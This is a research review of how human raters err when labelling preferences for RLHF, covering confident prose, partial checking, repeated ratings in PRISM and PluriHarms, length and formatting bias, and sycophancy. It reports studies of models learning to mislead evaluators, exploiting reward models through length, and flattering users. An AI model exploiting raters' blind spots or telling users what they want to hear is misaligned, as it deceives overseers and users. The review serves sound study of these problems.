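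The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected its code and found that the reward models never received the stories, and that the model in training received versions so short that 86 to 88% lacked the information needed to answer. Because both lacked the information to identify the right answer, training could improve little except persuasiveness. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% under the general reward, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. The newer model may explain part of that change, because the exploitation had already disappeared when they used it with the shortened stories. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the human evaluations.

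Their findings undermine the claim that standard training makes models misleading, at least on the story task. The findings do not change how the evaluators judged the outputs, including their approval of 30 to 47% of wrong outputs before any reinforcement learning.

### Errors in confident prose

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how an answer's tone affects the errors people find. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or no instruction about tone. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, and another, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked specific errors. The researchers also checked some of the answers themselves.

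| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, by crowdworkers | By the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the answers that had the most. They marked 57% as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in authoritative ones. Sampling may explain some of this difference, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so checking a few would have covered more of the answer. Sampling can't easily explain the gap between authoritative answers and answers written without instructions about tone, unless a confident tone also led people to check less. They may instead have checked the same claims and believed them more readily.

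The researchers knew their hypothesis when they made their checks, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores less than they should have, and much less than refusals did. Answers that people rated as more assertive got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. That correlation doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the scores, as good answers may simply sound more assured.

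### More time, practice and pay

If raters miss errors because they check too little, more checking should help. The closest thing to a test is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which crowdworkers fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. Specially trained raters supplied the correct labels. In the first wave, individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. Voting helped because most people were right about most sentences, which isn't true for the answer with one false claim in 20.

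In a later wave, when many of the same people had more practice, unassisted individuals reached 82.7%. Raters also worked more slowly, averaging 13 sentences an hour across the later wave's experiments, down from about 25 in the first wave. Practice, extra time, or both could explain the improvement.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) recorded how long 2,784 people took to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Time had almost no raw correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for people's characteristics and the experimental conditions, slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Neither study randomly assigned how long people spent.

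Paying people for accuracy did little to improve it. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% right, and accuracy on the hardest sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the top tenth of workers made no clear difference either. Both results suggest that lack of effort wasn't the main limit on accuracy, though the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment was only £0.75.

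### Help from an AI

An AI assistant can extend a rater's sample by searching for evidence that the rater wouldn't have had time to find, but it can also mislead the rater. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes overreliance in its usual sense, which includes both accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and leaving the AI a decision that it shouldn't make.

Jain and colleagues separated these effects using 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. Unassisted people were right 67.3% of the time. People who saw search results with quoted evidence, but not the AI's verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't lower it where the AI was wrong. Another group saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence. Their accuracy was 86% where the AI was right but significantly lower than unassisted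 people's where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Once raters had more practice, showing them only evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict and its confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on a wider range of questions. When an AI had low confidence on a question, they showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People mostly improved by adopting correct suggestions, so this kind of help does little about errors that both the AI and the rater miss.

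### Errors that raters can't recognise

A rater may look straight at a false claim and still believe it. Beck and colleagues' experiment nearly isolates this problem, because each person had the whole table and the rules for reading it on one screen. Of the errors the researchers planted, people caught 82% of misprints, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot.

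These rates can be put into the example with 20 claims. Suppose a rater who checks the false claim recognises the error with probability $r$. Even if raters check all 20 claims, the share who choose the flawed answer is

$$(1-r)\,\sigma(1)+r\,\sigma(-2).$$

With $r=0.82$, this is 23%. With $r=0.31$, it is 54%, about the same as when perfectly competent raters check only five claims. The majority is wrong whenever $r$ is below 0.38, however long raters spend reading. Most of these raters would still prefer the flawed answer after full inspection, so the true gap of −2 must then come from an expert.

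Chance misses should be scattered across raters and claims and become rarer with more checking, whereas failures of understanding should cluster on particular items. In Beck and colleagues' data, only 21% of people accepted a correct figure in one table, because recognizing it as correct required specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity. If people had guessed, about half would have accepted the figure, so most of them must have had a reason to reject it.

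These experiments provide little direct evidence about how much expert raters, the obvious remedy, would help. Xu and colleagues' participants were all lay people, and nobody gave specialists the same questions under the same conditions. The lay participants' majority answers were right 44.3% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions and 12.5% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

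Breaking a task into parts doesn't always help either. Xu and colleagues had an AI split questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, though they tested only a small number of questions. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The AI had split a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of them about whether the speaker was being deceptive.

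## Repeated ratings in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Raters can disagree about an answer without anyone making a mistake, because one may want a short reply and another a thorough one. Such lasting differences can split the labels just as sampling error does, and separating the two requires people to judge the same thing more than once. Few preference datasets include these repeats. Two that come close are PRISM, a set of scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, a set of scores for how harmful various requests to a chatbot are.

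### What one label per rater leaves open

In the sampling model, the share of raters who choose A is the average of $\sigma((\Delta+\varepsilon)/\eta)$ over their sampling errors $\varepsilon$. Suppose instead that raters see everything but have different true gaps $\Delta_i$. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, average the logit choices of $n$ such raters:

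$$P(A)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\eta}\right).$$

If raters' own gaps differ, writing each one as $\Delta+\varepsilon_i$ gives the same formula as sampling error. For example, with a noise level of 1 and a true gap of 2, raters choose A 77.5% of the time if their sampling errors have a standard deviation of 2. They choose A equally often if they make no sampling errors but their own gaps vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If each rater supplies only one label, no number of labels can distinguish the two cases. More reading time would raise A's share to 88% in the first case but wouldn't change it in the second.

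An even split is similarly ambiguous, because raters may all be indifferent or may form two groups with strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. Those results assume a known choice rule, so a rater's lasting misjudgment would count as a preference.

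Repeating the same comparison has a simple interpretation. Let $p_i$ be the chance that rater $i$ chooses A, and $\bar p$ its average over raters. Then

$$P(\text{two raters agree})=1-2\bar p(1-\bar p),$$

$$P(\text{one rater agrees with themselves})=1-2\bar p(1-\bar p)+2\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

Self-agreement exceeds agreement between raters by twice the variance between raters. In the example, raters with different values agree with each other 65% of the time and with themselves 78% of the time. As an earlier section showed, sampling errors give 65% self-agreement if they are fresh each time, but also 78% if raters remember them. Repeated ratings can therefore separate lasting influences from passing ones, but can't show whether the lasting ones are values or mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to ask raters to look more closely and see whether they change their minds.

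Published studies seldom measure both how often raters repeat their own choices and how often they agree with one another on the same task. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. The raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time in 2022. Combining these figures would imply a negative variance, which is impossible, so they can't describe the same people doing the same task.

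### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. This includes who the rater is, which instructions the rater followed, and random errors of judgment. Sampling error is therefore one kind of hidden context, and differences in raters' values, the rival explanation for a split vote, are another.

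In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. For 80% of customers, an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is better by 1 unit. For the other 20%, an answer that includes it is better by 10 units. Averaged over all customers, including it is better by 1.2 units. If customers choose without noise, 80% pick the answer without it, and a reward model trained on their choices scores that answer 1.39 higher. Every customer judged their own interest correctly, so the result is a mistake only by a standard that counts how much each person gains or loses.

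Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by average win rate (the Borda rule), whatever the hidden context. They also show that this ranking matches the order of the answers' average values if individual deviations from those averages are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. If some answers divide people more than others, the ranking can be wrong even when the majority in every pair favours the answer with the higher average value. Under the sampling model, the same reordering can happen when some answers are harder to judge than others, so finding it in a dataset wouldn't favour either explanation.

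Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether hidden context can be detected in real labels. They used Anthropic data in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. By their measure, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness labels, 77% on the harmlessness labels, and 53% on both together. The method thus detected a difference in instructions without being given those instructions. It can't show whether the remaining 11% and 23% in the separate sets came from disagreement or from error.

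### Pooling raters with different values

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no algorithm can always recover what raters value on average, even if there are only two raters, both are known to follow logit choice, and the number of labels is unlimited. For example, an option could receive 60% of the labels because both raters value it 0.41 more than the alternative, or because one values it 10 more and the other 1.39 less, an average gap of 4.3.

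Different values can also make majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits all three majorities. If raters share the same values and their errors are symmetric, every majority follows the true order, so no cycle can arise. A cycle in a large set of labels would therefore point to different values or asymmetric errors.

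Most datasets have too few labels per pair to show this. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually at most one person labels each comparison. They prove that reward learning then respects pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent ranking. But the "majority" for each pair is one person's choice, so this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If 77.5% of all raters would choose A over B, a single rater's label would still favour B 22.5% of the time.

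Developers who have several labels per pair can get the same guarantee by training on the majority choice for each pair. This would correct the ranking in the earlier example, where a hard-to-judge answer ranked second although most raters preferred it to each of its rivals. But it would make a reversal worse, as majority voting did for the answer with one false claim.

A more detailed reward model doesn't necessarily handle disagreement better. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part that comes from treating different answers as identical and a part that comes from cycles in the preferences. More detail reduces the first part but can expose more cycles. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

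### Lasting differences in judgments of harm

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each scored the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). To focus on borderline requests, the researchers had a language model write versions of each request at eleven levels of harm and took 64% of the final set from the middle three.

They then tested how well language models could predict a person's scores. When GPT-5 was given a person's scores for 100 requests, its predictions for the other 50 were off by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 points when it was given the group's average scores instead. Sampling error drawn afresh for each request can't help predict a person's scores on other requests, so the improvement must come from lasting differences between people.

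Those differences may come from how people use the scale rather than from their values. Someone who scores nearly everything around 50 is easier to predict from their own scores than from the group's, whatever they think about harm. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between requests.

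### The same answer scored twice

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains scores from 1,500 people in many countries, who received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each score is linked to an anonymous ID. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these IDs to look for people who had contradicted themselves. They argue that many preference labels don't record a real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels.

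They used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector and measured the similarity of prompts by the angle between their vectors. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

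The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, raters may have just liked one answer more than the other. An appendix gives much larger counts at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) inconsistent. The reported average difference across all 683 pairs is also 23.7 points. If only 136 of them differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by at least 59 on average, which seems implausibly high.

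Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand into four groups:

| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: no basis for a preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
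| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

The constructed preferences resemble the sampling model most closely, except that people sample considerations instead of claims in a text. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater scores the neutral reply high if balance comes to mind and low if evasion does.

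A model of incomplete reading doesn't explain the greeting well, because a greeting contains almost nothing to miss. The rater may have compared it with whichever other answers were fresh in memory, or answered at random. Greetings, thanks and similar exchanges made up 18 of the 44 pairs. The researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible.

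These 44 pairs can illustrate kinds of inconsistency, but they don't show how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed, and they don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores.

### The same request in different words

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that four differed in how harmful they were. More than half of the 240 inconsistencies came from those four pairs, which people had reason to score differently. In one of them, the average score was 28 for a prompt about how a school records grades and 51 for one about pupils' personal details.

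The three equivalent pairs are a better test. On these, 70.8% of people's scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by over 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
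| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individuals changed their scores for the app request a great deal, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as they would under ordinary noise or symmetric sampling error. For the reactor request, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and averaging over more people wouldn't remove that shift. One version asked how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output". Some people may have noticed only the harmless-sounding goal in the second version, which would be a lopsided sampling error. Others may reasonably have thought the second version was less dangerous.

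A follow-up survey also found some sensitivity to wording. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points between equivalent versions.

### Whether inconsistent raters are more permissive

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency has a direction, unlike ordinary noise. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency measure and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

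Random answers can look like permissiveness on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose a rater would score a prompt 85 but answers at random 30% of the time, with an average of 50. The rater's average score falls to $0.7\times85+0.3\times50=74.5$. A mild prompt moves the other way:

| Prompt | Attentive rater | Random 30% of the time | Always 10 points more permissive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 85 | 74.5 | 75 |
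| Borderline | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Mild | 15 | 25.5 | 5 |

The last two raters are almost indistinguishable on harmful prompts alone. But Li and colleagues chose equal proportions of prompts above and below the middle level of harm, so random answers should raise roughly as many scores as they lower. The 14 prompts in the wording test had an average score of 55. If the whole set is similar, a rater who answered entirely at random would average only about 5 points lower, so evenly spread random answers are unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. Inattentive people may not spread their answers evenly, though. Someone who enters 20 whenever they lose interest would lower the average without being permissive.

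A more serious problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They didn't use repeated prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into topics, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and topic with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the topic}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}.$$

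Prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in harm, so a careful rater who gives a score of 20 to a mild question about weapons and 90 to a dangerous one will look less consistent than a rater who gives 90 to every question about weapons.

The top of the scale can also create a spurious link between strictness and consistency. Suppose a rater scores eleven prompts 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and one topic contains the prompts scored 50 to 90. The rater's inconsistency on that topic is 0.23. A stricter rater who adds 30 to every score, up to the limit of 100, gets 0.12. Neither has made a random error, but the stricter one looks about twice as consistent because several scores are capped at 100. On a topic containing the prompts the first rater scored 10 to 50, the stricter rater would look less consistent, so the net effect depends on the mix of prompts.

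A better analysis would measure inconsistency from exact repeats and harm scores from separate prompts, and compare consistent and inconsistent raters at each level of harm. If the inconsistent raters score mild prompts higher and harmful ones lower, random answering is the likely cause. If they score prompts lower throughout, except where scores are already near zero, they are probably more permissive.

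The inconsistency measure varied much more between topics (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008), and none of the demographic or psychological traits predicted it well. The difference between topics could mean that some are harder to judge, which would produce the uneven error that leads to reordering, or that some contain a wider range of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as "harmful". According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% matches neither count alone, but it is about the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

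Even 11.3% is hard to attribute to inconsistency, because so many prompts are borderline that any change of panel could alter some verdicts, and the researchers don't compare their result with removing a random half of the raters. Evenly spread random answers also wouldn't reverse a clear majority. A rater who considers a prompt harmful but answers at random 30% of the time still scores it above 50 about 85% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

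Both datasets also record scores, whereas most reward models learn from choices. Suppose a person's repeated scores for the same answer differ by 20 points on average, with normally distributed errors. If that person scores two answers separately, the better one will get the higher score 66% of the time when it deserves 10 points more, and 88% of the time when it deserves 30 points more. A person who compares the answers side by side may do better, because a harsh mood lowers both scores and leaves the choice unchanged. Repeated scores may therefore make preference labels look more inconsistent than they are.

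## Preference for longer and more formatted answers

Raters choose the longer of two answers more often than chance, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the tendency. It may not be a mistake, since a longer answer can contain more information. The tendency could also arise if raters check a smaller share of a long answer than of a short one, but symmetric sampling error can't produce it.

### Length in early labels and rewards

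Early work found that RLHF makes language models wordier. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets, and how closely the scores of a reward model trained on each dataset correlated with answer length.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels favouring the longer answer | Correlation of reward with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
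| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a question site | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 |

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. If two answers differed only in length, that share would give a score gap of 0.23. Yet after reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. A strong length bias in a reward model is therefore poor evidence that people strongly prefer longer answers.

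*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones.

### Style-adjusted rankings

Public comparison sites try to separate length from quality statistically. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

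$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a language model's strength, $z$ lists the style differences between the two answers, and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each difference. The length entry in $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as 0.33 and 520 against 500 as 0.02. $z$ also includes differences in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

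After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis that also covers tone and emoji, reports weights of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival site's similar adjustment, which also accounts for how long answers take to load.

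These adjustments can't show that votes for long answers are mistaken. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, the regression may attribute some of the explanation's value to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and call their analysis observational.

### Experiments that change length or format

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared the answers. The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

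The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, they aimed for 1,800 in the new version. Twelve of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs, with the new versions replacing the weaker answers. The excellent answers' share of their choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

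Suppose being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Its share is then $50+Q+L$ before the change and $50+Q-L$ after, where $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else. This gives $L=13.3$ and $Q=7.0$, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. But the experiment didn't hold content fixed, and the extra 800 words may have included useful analysis, which would make the lawyers' change of mind reasonable.

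*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) kept content closer to constant by having a language model rewrite answers to add redundant words or turn prose into a list. It collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The AI models tested chose the list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. People chose lists about as often as the reward models did. But across five features (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user), having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model.

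*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a weaker human preference for formatting. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 pairs of texts, each pair giving the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. They chose markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Four of five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

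The AI judges, all from 2025 or earlier, differed in their preference for length. When comparing short answers with expanded versions of them, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points more often. An AI judge's preference for length therefore can't replace a measurement of human raters.

### Value, taste and sampling

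If raters prefer long answers because they contain more useful content, padding shouldn't help. Two observational studies suggest that longer answers are not always more valuable. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed better understanding after answers with more concrete explanation, but worse understanding after longer ones. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers were longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

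Raters may also like length for its own sake, or treat it as a sign of effort. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) offers some evidence that raters have lasting preferences about length. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Sampling error that was independent in each conversation wouldn't produce this link.

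According to the sampling explanation, raters prefer longer answers because these contain more good points to notice, and raters are less likely to check any one of their errors. This explanation works only if raters' mistakes favor longer answers, because symmetric mistakes would split the votes evenly between equally good answers and never give the worse of two answers a majority.

### How unequal checking favours length

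The following examples extend the sampling model and don't come from the studies above. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims and a long one makes 30, and the extra 20 are true but worthless. Each answer contains one false claim that lowers its value by 3, so the two are equally good. A rater who checks five random claims in each answer has a 50% chance of finding the short answer's error but only a 17% chance of finding the long one's.

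Let $p_S$ and $p_L$ be these two chances. Raters who find both errors or neither are evenly split, so the share choosing the long answer is

$$P(\text{long})=\frac12+(p_S-p_L)\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{3}{\eta}\right)-\frac12\right].$$

At a noise level of 1, 65% of raters choose the long answer, and a reward model would give the worthless padding a bonus of 0.62. The result doesn't depend on raters underestimating errors on average. If they extrapolate from what they find to the whole answer, as in the earlier example with one false claim among twenty, 62% still choose the long answer.

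| Claims checked in short answer | Claims checked in long answer | Share choosing the long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 10 | 20 | 65% |
| 10 | 30 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 50% |

As raters check more, their preference for the longer answer first grows, because extra checking is more likely to reveal the error in the short answer than the error in the long one. The preference shrinks only after they have checked the whole short answer. If they check the same fraction of both answers, as in the last row, the preference disappears, however small that fraction is.

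Raters may also notice good points at a glance but find errors only by checking. Suppose a long answer makes 30 claims and a short one makes 10. Each claim seems to add 0.1 to the answer's value, but one in ten is false and subtracts 1, so both answers are worth zero. If raters check five claims in each, they find half an error per answer on average, so they value the long answer at 2.5 and the short one at 0.5. The gap of 2 falls to 1 if they check half of each answer, and to zero if they check everything.

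The model makes no clear prediction about formatting. A list makes an answer's good points easier to count, which should help the answer, but it also makes errors easier to find.

### A test that separates the explanations

Reading time alone is a poor test of whether sampling explains the preference for longer answers. If raters have a fixed taste for length, or always use it as a cue, the preference should persist however much they check. But a sampling effect can also strengthen with extra checks before it weakens, as the table shows. And a preference that fades with reading time might have another cause, because raters might use length only when they haven't read enough to judge.

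A better experiment would use pairs that differ only in worthless padding and fix the total number of claims that raters check. One group would choose which claims to check, and the other would have to check the same fraction of the claims in each answer. If sampling contributes to the preference for longer answers, the preference should be weaker in the second group, and absent there if missed errors are the only cause. If raters simply like longer answers, the preference should persist in both groups. If they use length as a substitute for reading, it should weaken about equally in both. If they prefer long answers only for their content, neither group should favour the padding.

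Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Marking passages added little time in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, so guided checking need not add much time.

The closest comparison comes from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), in which 94 people rated the same chatbot answers as text or as synthetic speech. Listeners had to play each answer to the end, while readers could skip. The same increase in length raised ratings by 4.9 points out of 100 for readers and 3.5 for listeners. That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and most of the length effect remained for listeners. Skipping could explain the difference, but listeners also couldn't see how long an answer looked, may have found long recordings tedious, and spent more time on each pair (136 seconds, compared with 79 for readers).

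The lawyers' judgments give mixed evidence. They chose the better answer, which was almost always longer, in 70.8% of the slower half of their judgments and 64.9% of the faster half. Extra time may have helped them recognize quality or notice more errors in the short answers. Yang and colleagues didn't assign reading time, so the slower judgments may also have come from different lawyers or tasks than the faster ones.

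When lawyers instead scored each answer against a list of criteria, the higher-quality answer won only 54.2% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. A list of criteria may spread attention more evenly, as the sampling explanation requires. But the criteria may also have missed real differences in quality, since about three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

The size of the length gap hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time when the answers differed by at most 337 words, and 65.7% when they differed by at least 962. A simple rule that longer is better would produce this pattern. If unequal checking caused the preference, it should grow with the gap, other things being equal, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

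Raters read more of some answers than others, but reading records don't show that they neglect long ones. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, participants uncovered about 55% of the words. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. If skipping mainly hid errors, the less-read answer should have won more often, but people may also stop reading an answer once they have ruled it out. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that annotators take longer over longer texts, with a typical correlation of 0.47, so they don't make a fixed number of checks. Their reading time could still grow more slowly than the text, in which case they would check a smaller fraction of long answers.

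## Preference for answers that agree with the user

A rater who likes agreement will favour one answer if the user believes a claim and the opposite answer if the user rejects it, whereas a rater's preference for long answers doesn't depend on who asked the question. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Users are often right, so counting all agreement as sycophancy overstates the problem.

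### Judging answers to someone else's question

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

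The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers compared an answer that explained the mistake with one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible.

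This pattern looks like compression, which the sampling model predicts if raters can recall fewer relevant facts about the more plausible misconceptions. It could arise even if raters had no preference for agreement, because a well-written falsehood can fool someone with no stake in the question.

### Judging answers to one's own question

People seem to like agreement more when they are the ones asking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports one study with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, and trusted the sycophantic AI more.

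In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. They may have enjoyed the agreement without misjudging how useful the answers were.

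This preference has limits. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Participants rated neutral or affirmative answers higher than both critical and openly sycophantic ones.

### An audit of three preference datasets

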